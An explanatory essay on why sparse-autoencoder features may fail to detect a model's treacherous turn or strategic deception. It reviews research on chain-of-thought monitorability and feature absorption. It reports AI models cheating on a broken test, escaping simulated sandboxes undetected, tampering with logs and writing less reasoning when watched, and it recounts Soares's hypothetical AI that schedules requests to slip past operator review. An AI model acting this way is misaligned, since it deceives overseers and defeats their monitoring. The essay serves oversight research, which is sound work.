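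Finally, a model might not store a treacherous turn in any form, and instead find the opportunity through general problem-solving when it arises. AISI describes a test of hacking ability that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It could hardly have planned this beforehand, because the misconfiguration was an accident. AISI describes the episode as cheating, which requires no hidden aim, but a treacherous turn could begin the same way. A detector would then have to catch the turn after the model discovers the opportunity and before it takes its first harmful action, which could be a few tokens or, for an agent on a long task, several hours.

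### Deception built from harmless steps

Even during that time, the model's reasoning might not look like a plan to deceive. *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues that an AI deceives its operators because doing so would in fact advance its aims, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting useful facts. On this view, the deception doesn't come from some of the AI's thoughts having a property called deceptiveness.

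Soares illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that is helping to design a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Because its developers trained it against deception, it has an internal check that blanks out any thought resembling a step towards deceiving someone.

The problem starts when the AI reviews its own instructions for possible flaws. It notices that longer instructions have led to longer delays at the laboratory, and extrapolates to a risk of more than 1% that the next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. In fact, the delays occur because operators inspect long outputs and often discard them, but the AI's training has left it with no memory of the discarded outputs. The check stops it from asking how to avoid the operators' review, but it can still look for patterns in the delays. It finds that they depend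 on the length and novelty of the instructions and on the kind of questions the operators ask that day.

This line of thought keeps stalling, so another process in the AI tries to repair it. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, a format the AI also uses for strategy games and network routing. Some nodes represent the operators, and the connection weights represent how carefully each operator tends to check. A search through the graph then finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after a dozen or so much smaller ones. The internal check has never had to work on graphs, and extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play games or route networks.

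An SAE applied to this AI would presumably show features for delays, scheduling, graphs and search. The closest thing to a warning sign would be the weights for how carefully each operator checks, but an assistant that plans work around busy colleagues needs similar weights.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger. A later reviewer ranks the essay among the most important on the alignment problem but thought the argument should rely less on stories. The story is a thought experiment, so it can show that harmless steps may add up to deception, but not how often they would.

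Mark Xu of ARC, an alignment research group, raised several objections to a draft. He asked why a blocked AI would turn to graph search when a far more mundane method might work. He also thought that the AI in the story fails to understand the consequences of its actions, and that most people who want non-deceptive AI hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just to punish deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who seemed to think punishing deception would be enough. He also argued that the AI understands its own workings but doesn't care about reporting them, and that making it care is the difficult part.

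Another objection, which bears more directly on detection, is that a model people can still switch off has to take them into account. If it never considered how its operators would react, it would openly ask for their help with aims they reject, and they would stop it. To avoid that, it must at some point compute, in some form, why the evasive action works better than the open one, and the result must affect what it does next. Soares's own story fits this, since the operators appear in the graph. On this view, the activations do contain the evidence, but it is hard to recognise because its format is unfamiliar.

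The objection is a good one, but it doesn't cover every case. Heuristics let a capable system rule out whole classes of action without evaluating them, so the model might never represent the open alternative. Training can also reward habits that happen to mislead people, much as humans present their actions in a flattering light without deciding to deceive anyone. Even if training favoured such a habit because it deceives people, a search for thoughts about deceiving them would miss it.

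As part of a solution, Soares suggests that overseers restrict the subjects an AI may think about, flag every clever new combination of ideas that sharply raises its predicted chance of success, and have people review the flagged cases. Such jumps might be easier to define than deception, but honest discoveries would cause them too.

### Intentions and mechanisms

Even if the activations contain the evidence, researchers would still need to know what makes a pattern of numbers count as deception. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of intentions, as something that acts on its beliefs and desires. A feature is part of a description of how the network computes its output. The essay *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that nobody yet knows how to translate reliably between these two kinds of description, and that even much more knowledge of mechanisms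 would probably not be enough to build a reliable deception detector.

It would be convenient if each intentional state, such as a belief or an aim, matched one internal variable. Refusal comes close, because some models have a single direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so researchers can tell from one variable whether the model has decided to refuse. Much work on SAEs implicitly assumes that beliefs and aims will work the same way.

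An intentional state could consist of several simpler states, each with its own mechanism. A network could also store the same fact in several slightly different versions and use one or another depending on how someone words a question. A detector that picked up only one of these versions would miss the others.

In the hardest case, no part of the mechanism corresponds to the state. The essay's example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. Its knowledge that one move is better than another lies in the search as a whole, so there is no single place to read it from. Similarly, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a pattern called a glider travels across the grid although the rules contain nothing about gliders. Looking for the deception feature could be the same mistake as that of the visitor imagined by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle,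 who sees the colleges, libraries and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

The essay proposes splitting strategic deception into abilities that researchers can study separately. A strategic deceiver needs a model of the world that includes what other people think, as well as models of itself and the user. It also needs to pursue goals over a long period and, if someone reads its written reasoning, to keep some reasoning hidden. Models use these abilities often enough for researchers to train classifiers on them, which isn't true of a real treacherous turn.

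Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* uses a similar breakdown to argue that a model is safe. It tests whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and whether it can reason about getting around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully. Passing them proves much less, because a good assistant has many of the same abilities. A tutor, for instance, has to understand a pupil's mistaken beliefs.

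A warning signal can be useful without a theory that links intentions to mechanisms. If a direction in the activations is active in every lie that researchers can construct and inactive otherwise, they have good reason to monitor it. But without such a theory, they would have no reason to expect the direction to work in a situation unlike any they have tried, and a treacherous turn may well be one.

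### Why written reasoning is not enough

Overseers would have less need to read activations if they could rely on what models write. Current models usually write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers typically have one AI model review the actions and written reasoning of another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Monitorability is how well such monitors can catch a misbehaving system.

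In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, described written reasoning as the most informative signal available to monitors, but one under significant pressure. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

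One of these is the need to write reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and had them answer without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model AISI had tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took.

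Researchers call reasoning like this, which affects the output but doesn't appear in the model's text, unverbalized reasoning. Solving equations differs from plotting against overseers, so the 40 minutes don't translate directly into a length of plan. But deciding to behave well today because someone may be watching seems much simpler than solving a hard competition problem.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told them to leave certain content out, recent models did better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

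OpenAI has become less optimistic over the year about monitoring models' written reasoning. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this weakness as reassuring for safety. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They consider measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

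Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further. In a test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model could have many reasons to write less when it is monitored, but overseers then have less reasoning to examine.

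Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe substitute. AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected 45% of the time when it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

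Some evidence also favours written reasoning. OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, and in those cases the written reasoning remained transparent. The evaluation group METR found no evidence that the model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

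According to *Loss of Oversight*, methods that read a model's internals are a promising backstop but are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have started to use linear probes in some products, while auditors use more advanced methods only experimentally.

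## Why sparsity favours surface cues over abstract structure

A sparse autoencoder can only make up for gaps in a model's written reasoning if its features preserve the trace of a plan. The training loss doesn't measure whether a feature helps to recognise a plan. A recurring word takes few active features to represent, but the reasoning that goes with it may take so many that leaving it out lowers the loss.

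### A word that survives and a pattern that doesn't

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for a simplified case. Take a model that is backtracking, which means giving up one approach to a problem and trying another. Its text often contains the word "wait", but the rest varies with the problem, the steps and the phrasing. They write the activation as

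h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction for the cue, "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The random vector g stands for everything that varies, and is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other. Its squared length averages 1, so b sets the size of the spread-out part.

Suppose the dictionary contains all k directions and the code minimises the usual loss, with penalty λ. Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for the code along each one separately. If the activation has strength x along a direction, the best code shrinks x by λ/2, or sets it to zero if x is smaller than λ/2. This is the same shrinkage that turned 5 into 4.5 in the earlier example.

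Now let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue and the spread-out part have the same energy (squared length) on average. The cue loses 0.2 and survives at 0.8, which is 0.64 in energy. The spread-out part loses 0.2 along *every* direction, and it has little to lose in each. Over 400 directions its typical strength is 0.05 per direction, so a coordinate has to be four times its typical size to leave any trace. The theorem says that the energy recovered from the spread-out part is, on average, at most

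b²Ψ(u), where u = λ√(k−1)/(2b) and Ψ(u) = √(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u

The proof also contains an exact expression, which gives even smaller values than the bound.

| Directions (k − 1) | Typical strength in each | u | Bound on recovered energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

A feature that responds to the word "wait" separates backtracking from ordinary text well, so someone comparing the two would find it and might label it "backtracking". But the feature would also activate on a request to wait by the entrance, and it would miss a traveller who finds the road blocked and turns round. A feature labelled "evading oversight" could fail in the same way if it tracks the word "oversight".

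The theorem covers only decoding with a perfect dictionary. A real SAE has to find the directions during training first, and would probably do worse for that reason. The theorem's most important assumption is that g is Gaussian with mean zero, so two episodes of backtracking have only the cue in common. If the model also had a single direction for "this approach has failed", that direction would act as a second cue and survive the penalty just as easily. Some models seem to represent refusal with a single direction like this. The theorem therefore shows what happens to a concept that a model stores diffusely, but it doesn't show that models store reasoning or plans to deceive that way. Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments, and they leave open the possibility that the relevant information is spread over many features.

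The type of SAE also matters. For Top-K SAEs, the paper proves that the share of energy recovered from the spread-out part is at most K/(k−1) × (2 ln(2(k−1)) + 2), while a strong enough cue survives at full strength. With K = 10, this allows up to 38% for 400 directions and 2% for 10,000. With K = 50, as in some of the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, it allows up to about 20% for 5,000 directions. That limit is much milder than the table's figures, though the 50 features also have to represent everything else at that token.

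### Reading more than one token at a time

A standard SAE treats each token's activation as a separate example. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why SAEs learn features such as one in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to "The" at the start of a sentence. Subject matter and intent usually stay the same from one token to the next, while grammar changes with every word. Their SAE therefore sets aside 20% of its features for high-level content. An extra loss term rewards these features for being similarly active on adjacent tokens and differently active on tokens from other texts.

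The autoencoder explained 75% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, about the same as two standard designs. Classifiers using a few of its features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question than classifiers using features from the standard designs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a related change, in which each feature learns its own timescale.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address the "wait" problem. One of their designs averages the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and trains the SAE to reconstruct the average. They searched each dictionary for a backtracking feature, fixed its threshold, and then tested it on passages rewritten to keep the backtracking but remove the cue words. The chunk-level feature detected 66% of these passages, while features from two token-level SAEs, one of them the temporal design,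 detected under 5%. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% tracked a stable concept that no surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE.

I think this is the best evidence that the training objective is at least partly to blame. If one feature can detect backtracking across different wordings, then episodes of backtracking share something in the activations, contrary to the Gaussian assumption, and the token-level SAEs missed it. But the result comes from one layer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and choosing the feature required labelled passages. On passages that kept their original wording, the temporal SAE did best.

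Averaging also weakens brief signals that a detector may need. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual features in token-level SAEs often activate at scattered positions, which is a good reason to pool them. But if a model considers betraying its overseers at only 2 tokens out of 256, averaging reduces the signal of that thought to less than 1% of its strength.

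### What the reconstruction leaves out

Whatever the penalty removes from the features ends up in the reconstruction error. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, this error was up to 35% of the variance. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

The SAEs are leaving out something systematic, because their errors, unlike pure noise, can be partly predicted from the activation. A linear formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variation in its squared size. Large SAEs also had their biggest errors on mostly the same passages as small ones.

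Engels and colleagues split the error into the part that the linear formula predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes concepts that larger dictionaries learn. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed level of sparsity. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. The difference is modest, but it suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features left to find.

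A larger dictionary therefore helps, but with diminishing returns. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, quote the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of features. This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and no dictionary of any size would get below 18.6%. Shi and colleagues warn that this floor is an extrapolation, and nobody has proved that the remaining error is irreducible.

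Engels and colleagues replaced the one-pass encoder with a step-by-step search for the right combination of features. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

The missing fifth may still be important, because variance is a poor guide to importance, as two experiments in the survey by Shi and colleagues show. In one, researchers split a concept's vector into a component built from directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, and a remainder. The first component held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same component of another concept brought that other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

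In the other experiment, the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model had no effect on its output after the first token. A standard SAE still used 593 features to describe it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. This objective makes the features follow what the model uses, but using it alone also made them differ from one training run to the next.

An overseer can measure the reconstruction error at every token to see where the features leave something out, but this doesn't show what is missing. A plan could be encoded in the error at a token where the features look harmless and the error is no larger than usual.

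### Splitting and absorption

A general concept can also disappear because the SAE splits it into narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. This leaves no feature for punctuation in general, although the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour. A detector would have the same problem if its dictionary had features for hiding a bug, hiding a log entry and hiding a price, but none for hiding things in general.

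The loss can favour splitting data into subcategories that don't exist. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with only two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, for penalties up to about λ = 7.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature for female names that activates on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. The label "female names" would look right, since every passage that activates the feature contains a female name.

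The sparsity penalty can favour such gaps even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose one direction, w₁, represents that the model is hiding something, and another, w₂, represents that it is hiding it from an overseer. w₂ never occurs without w₁. Out of 100 tokens, 90 contain only w₁ and 10 contain both, and each direction has strength 1 whenever it is present.

With one feature per direction, the total activity is 90 + 2 × 10 = 110. If the second feature's direction changes to w₁ + w₂, and the first feature switches off whenever the second is active, the reconstruction is still perfect but the total activity falls to 90 + 10 = 100. If the penalty also counts the greater length of the new direction, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the total is about 104, still below 110. The general feature for hiding something is now inactive in exactly the ten cases that involve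 an overseer.

This follows a general construction by Shi and colleagues. It shows that absorption beats having one feature per direction in this case, but not that training always leads to absorption. They also describe an example from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with S worked well overall but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Removing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 points relative to the wrong letters, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption in this spelling task reached about 35%, and it rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Nobody knows how common absorption is for concepts like concealment.

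In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured gaps without first deciding what a feature means. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. They tested about 2,000 features from a dictionary of a million, and most scored well. But of the 1,347 with the clearest meanings, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found the passages that failed to activate a feature almost as similar to the originals as other real examples were, so the failures were not due to poorly written passages.

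Those figures may be too favourable. To make the test fair, Tian and colleagues left out features that were rarely active or needed a longer context, which excluded 79% of features at this size. A feature for long-term planning could easily be among them. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven types of SAE they compared. This is evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary will fill the gaps.

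By contrast, a small dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts can reduce its error by merging concepts that tend to occur together, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. For example, a merged feature for secrecy and security would be constantly active in a model that manages passwords.

Several groups have changed the training objective to deal with this. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one concept over redundant features. Matryoshka SAEs train a small dictionary inside a larger one and require the small one to rebuild the activation alone, which pushes it towards general features. *Tree SAE* arranges features in a hierarchy. Shi and colleagues point out that nesting imposes a hierarchy from the start and doesn't show that the model uses the same one.

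The other remedy is to read features in groups. In the overseer example, the information is still available because the second feature is active in all ten cases. An alarm covering both features would catch all ten. But someone has to know that the two features belong together, and the second one's label might mention only supervisors or audit logs.

### No right size for a dictionary

Small dictionaries can merge concepts, and large ones can split them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that no size in between produces features that match the model's own units. The paper defines canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

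In their example, a network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, just as it favoured one direction over two for the activation (3, 4).

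To test this on a real model, they trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so they contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature dictionary had nothing like it. Other features overlapped with what the smaller dictionary already contained.

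Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary to see whether these would break down further, and they did. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. On average, about four components were active for each feature, and together they explained 55% of the variance of the directions. This is fairly strong evidence that many features are compounds, though it doesn't establish that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The study covered two small models and did not include very large dictionaries.

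Compound features can help a detector. A single feature for "hiding this from my overseers until later" would be much more informative than separate features for concealment, overseers and delay. But nobody chooses which compounds form, and a combination that is rare in the training text is unlikely to become one.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several autoencoder sizes and pick the one that suits the task. This is practical for sentiment or toxic language, because researchers have plenty of examples on which to compare sizes. Because they have no examples of a treacherous turn, they would have to choose a size using a substitute task and hope that it also works for detecting the real thing.

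Features can also change when the dictionary size stays the same and only the random starting point differs. Leask and colleagues checked this with 3,072 features and found that 94% of the features from one training run had a close match in another. Shi and colleagues describe a later study of the features without a match. These mostly tracked uncommon surface patterns and had little effect individually, but as a group they occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run. This supports reading groups of features instead of single ones. It also means that a list of dangerous features compiled for one dictionary would need to be rechecked for the next.

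### Concepts too rare to get a feature

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them where they reduce the loss most. If a concept has a squared size of 1 and occurs once in ten million tokens, a feature for it lowers the average error by at most 0.0000001. A feature for a formatting quirk with a squared size of 0.01 that occurs once in a thousand tokens can lower it by a hundred times as much. Unless there are features to spare, the quirk gets a feature instead of the rare concept.

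Real dictionaries show this pattern. According to Engels and colleagues, the work on Claude 3 Sonnet found that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurs predicts whether the SAE has a feature for it. Shi and colleagues report the same for artificial data, where training recovered the directions of frequent concepts much better than those of rare ones.

A model's plan against its overseers might occur in only a handful of conversations, or in no recorded ones. Detection would then depend on features that the SAE learned from text about people betraying others.

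One natural remedy is to train a specialised SAE on text that is rich in the concept. For a treacherous turn, this text could be transcripts of models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. More examples increase the value of learning a feature for the concept, but training still favours surface cues. Ma and colleagues included an SAE trained partly on reasoning text, and none of the features they tested from it met their criteria for tracking reasoning either.

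A more basic objection to specialised dictionaries is that almost any description reconstructs the activations well on a narrow enough set of text. With a single activation, one could call the whole vector "the feature" and get a perfect reconstruction that explains nothing. A model has limited room in its weights, so it presumably handles many tasks with a smaller number of general algorithms. Dictionaries that each fit one kind of text could together describe all of those tasks and still miss the algorithms.

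That would be especially bad for detecting strategic deception. If such deception comes from general problem-solving, as Soares argues, features fitted to known examples of lying would be of little use for predicting what a model does in a new situation.

This objection assumes that capable models use general algorithms, which is far from certain. They may instead combine a huge number of crude heuristics, each useful in a narrow range of cases. Piecemeal features would then describe the model fairly, and such a model might be less likely to develop a new kind of deception. Some explanations found on narrow sets of text have also held up on examples designed to break them. I don't think anyone can settle this yet, but this uncertainty makes good reconstruction across all kinds of text a sensible minimum requirement for a detector.

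### Structure that is not a single direction

An SAE feature is one direction with a strength, so a single feature can't capture some structures. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and no single direction describes the position on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it. A study of Llama-3.1-8B that Shi and colleagues review found roughly this pattern in curved structures. On a curve that represents years, most dictionaries learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade. Reconstruction kept improving until the researchers had combined far more features than the curve had dimensions.

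A schemer may also need to track quantities that vary by degree, such as the likelihood that someone is watching or the time left before a shutdown. If a model stores such a quantity on a curve, each feature would cover a narrow range of values. A label written from the feature's top-activating examples would then describe that range, or the kind of text that happened to go with it.

Researchers would again have to find the right group of features. In Llama-3.1-8B, grouping features by how similar their directions are failed to separate colours, days and temperatures, but grouping them by which features are active together did separate them. The researchers who ran this test knew in advance that they were looking for colours and days. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has compared the methods on a common set of known answers.

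A model can represent a concept as a clear shape without using that shape. GPT-2 Small has clean circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions that required counting in days. The circle may even come from a dozen ordinary directions packed into fewer dimensions, in which case the SAE's format would not be wrong.

### Features that match the input but don't affect the output

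Even a feature that responds to the right property of the input may not affect what the model does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) studied small models trained on artificial languages, including strings of matched brackets and sentences from a simplified English grammar. Because the rules of such languages are fully known, researchers can tell which properties of the input a feature tracks. Many features were interpretable, but features that correlated with a property of the input did not always have a causal effect on the model's computation. The results also depended heavily on the training setup.

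A detector can use features that don't cause treacherous behaviour, as long as they stay correlated with it. But if a feature tracks mentions of oversight in the prompt and has no effect on the model's decisions, it will be just as active in an honest model given the same prompt. A feature that affects the decision is more likely to differ between an honest model and a treacherous one.

Menon and colleagues therefore want training to reward causal features from the start, and they made a first attempt in their artificial languages. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) leave the SAE as it is and change how researchers interpret it. They compare each feature's direction with the model's weights to work out which words the feature makes more likely, then remove the feature to check.

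In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a clear set of related words, such as "trust" and "distrust". Liu and Deng removed features of this kind in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88 to 100% of pairs, this changed the predicted word's score more than removing a comparable feature did.

This is better evidence about what a feature does than a label based on the passages that activate it, but it works best for features tied to particular words. A feature that makes a model more likely to write "trust" could contribute to either an honest or a deceptive answer.

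## Tests of features said to represent reasoning

The theorem about surface cues applies to an idealised dictionary, so a feature in a real model might still track reasoning. Several groups report finding such features, based on where the features are active and what happens when researchers amplify them or copy them from one run to another. Ma and colleagues then separated reasoning from the wording that usually comes with it, and found that the features they tested tracked the wording.

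### Features chosen by ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length before it answers. They compared R1's written reasoning with formal solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that were much more common in the reasoning. People use these words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", when they hesitate, explore or reconsider.

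Their ReasonScore ranks features by how much more active they are around those words than elsewhere:

ReasonScore = s_near × H^0.7 − s_far

Here s_near is the feature's share of all features' average activity from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it, and s_far is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds to all ten equally. A feature with 0.4% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.3% if it responds to all ten equally. If it responds equally to just two of them, H is 0.30 and the score falls to 0.07%. The score favours features that respond to all ten words, but it doesn't measure whether any reasoning is going on.

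Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536, read the passages that activated them, and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model by adding each feature's direction at twice its highest observed activity. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one feature raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4%, and another lengthened the reasoning by 20.5%, from about 3,900 tokens to 4,700. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a third feature raised the number solved from 16 to 20 and slightly shortened the reasoning.

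These are the best results among selected features. When Galichin and colleagues tested all 46 features on MATH-500, nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They kept the nine best, plus one that shortened the reasoning, and again reported results on MATH-500. A gain of 2.2 points is 11 problems, and selecting features on the same test exaggerates such a gain. The AIME gain doesn't have that flaw, but it is only four problems, and the best of ten features will often gain a few by luck.

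Galichin and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing models before and after reasoning training. None of the 46 features had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary text. Adding reasoning text alone produced matches for 4% of them, and switching to the reasoning model alone produced none. With both changes, 51 to 60% had a match, depending on the order in which they were made. So the features are not just a response to words like "perhaps" that any model would have. They could still be the way a reasoning-trained model represents such words, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity threshold would miss a feature whose direction had rotated during training.

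### Copying features and steering a larger model

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave school mathematics problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. One kind of prompt contained only the problem, and the other put three worked examples with step-by-step solutions before it. They trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, on activations from layer 2 at the last token, and copied the activity of some features from the worked-example run into the problem-only run.

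In the larger model, with the larger of two dictionaries, copying two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2. If the logarithms are natural, that makes the answer about 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, copying features did not reliably help and often hurt.

Features picked at random often helped the larger model more than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But the model had not written any reasoning when they read its activations, so the copied features may only have carried information about the kind of answer the worked examples lead up to. Using two separately trained SAEs is also a problem, because features with the same number need not mean the same thing in both.

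The largest model in this line of work is the full DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs for it, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Goodfire found a feature for backtracking, among others. It also steered the model with a division feature on the question "What is 1024 times 2?" and used a feature labelled "answer quickly" to shorten the model's reasoning about the meaning of life.

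Steering failed from the start of the reasoning and worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Steering some features too strongly brought back the original behaviour before the output became incoherent. Goodfire suspects that the model recognises its own confusion and corrects for it, which would make it harder to suppress dishonest answers by steering. The work shows that researchers can train SAEs at this scale and that some of the features affect behaviour. But Goodfire chose its examples by hand, and it reports no test of whether the backtracking feature activates when backtracking is expressed in unfamiliar words.

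### Three criteria and a few inserted words

To test whether a feature represents reasoning, Ma and colleagues require three things of it. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not respond to text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

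They searched for such features in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning text or the method of ranking features. They used six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and for one of them used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. The reasoning text came from mathematics problems or general questions with written-out reasoning, and the ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages, books and papers. Passages were 64 tokens long.

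For each feature, the researchers recorded the highest activity in every passage and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for reasoning text and ordinary text divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. They took the 100 features with the highest d as candidates, except in two configurations that used other rankings and one that yielded only 78. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they distinguished reasoning text from ordinary text.

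Ma and colleagues then found the tokens on which each candidate feature was most active and inserted three of them into ordinary passages. They also tried two- and three-token phrases and versions that kept some of the usual context, and counted whichever had the largest effect. The insertions made 45 to 90% of the candidates measurably more active in the main configurations and 43 to 96% in the other eight.

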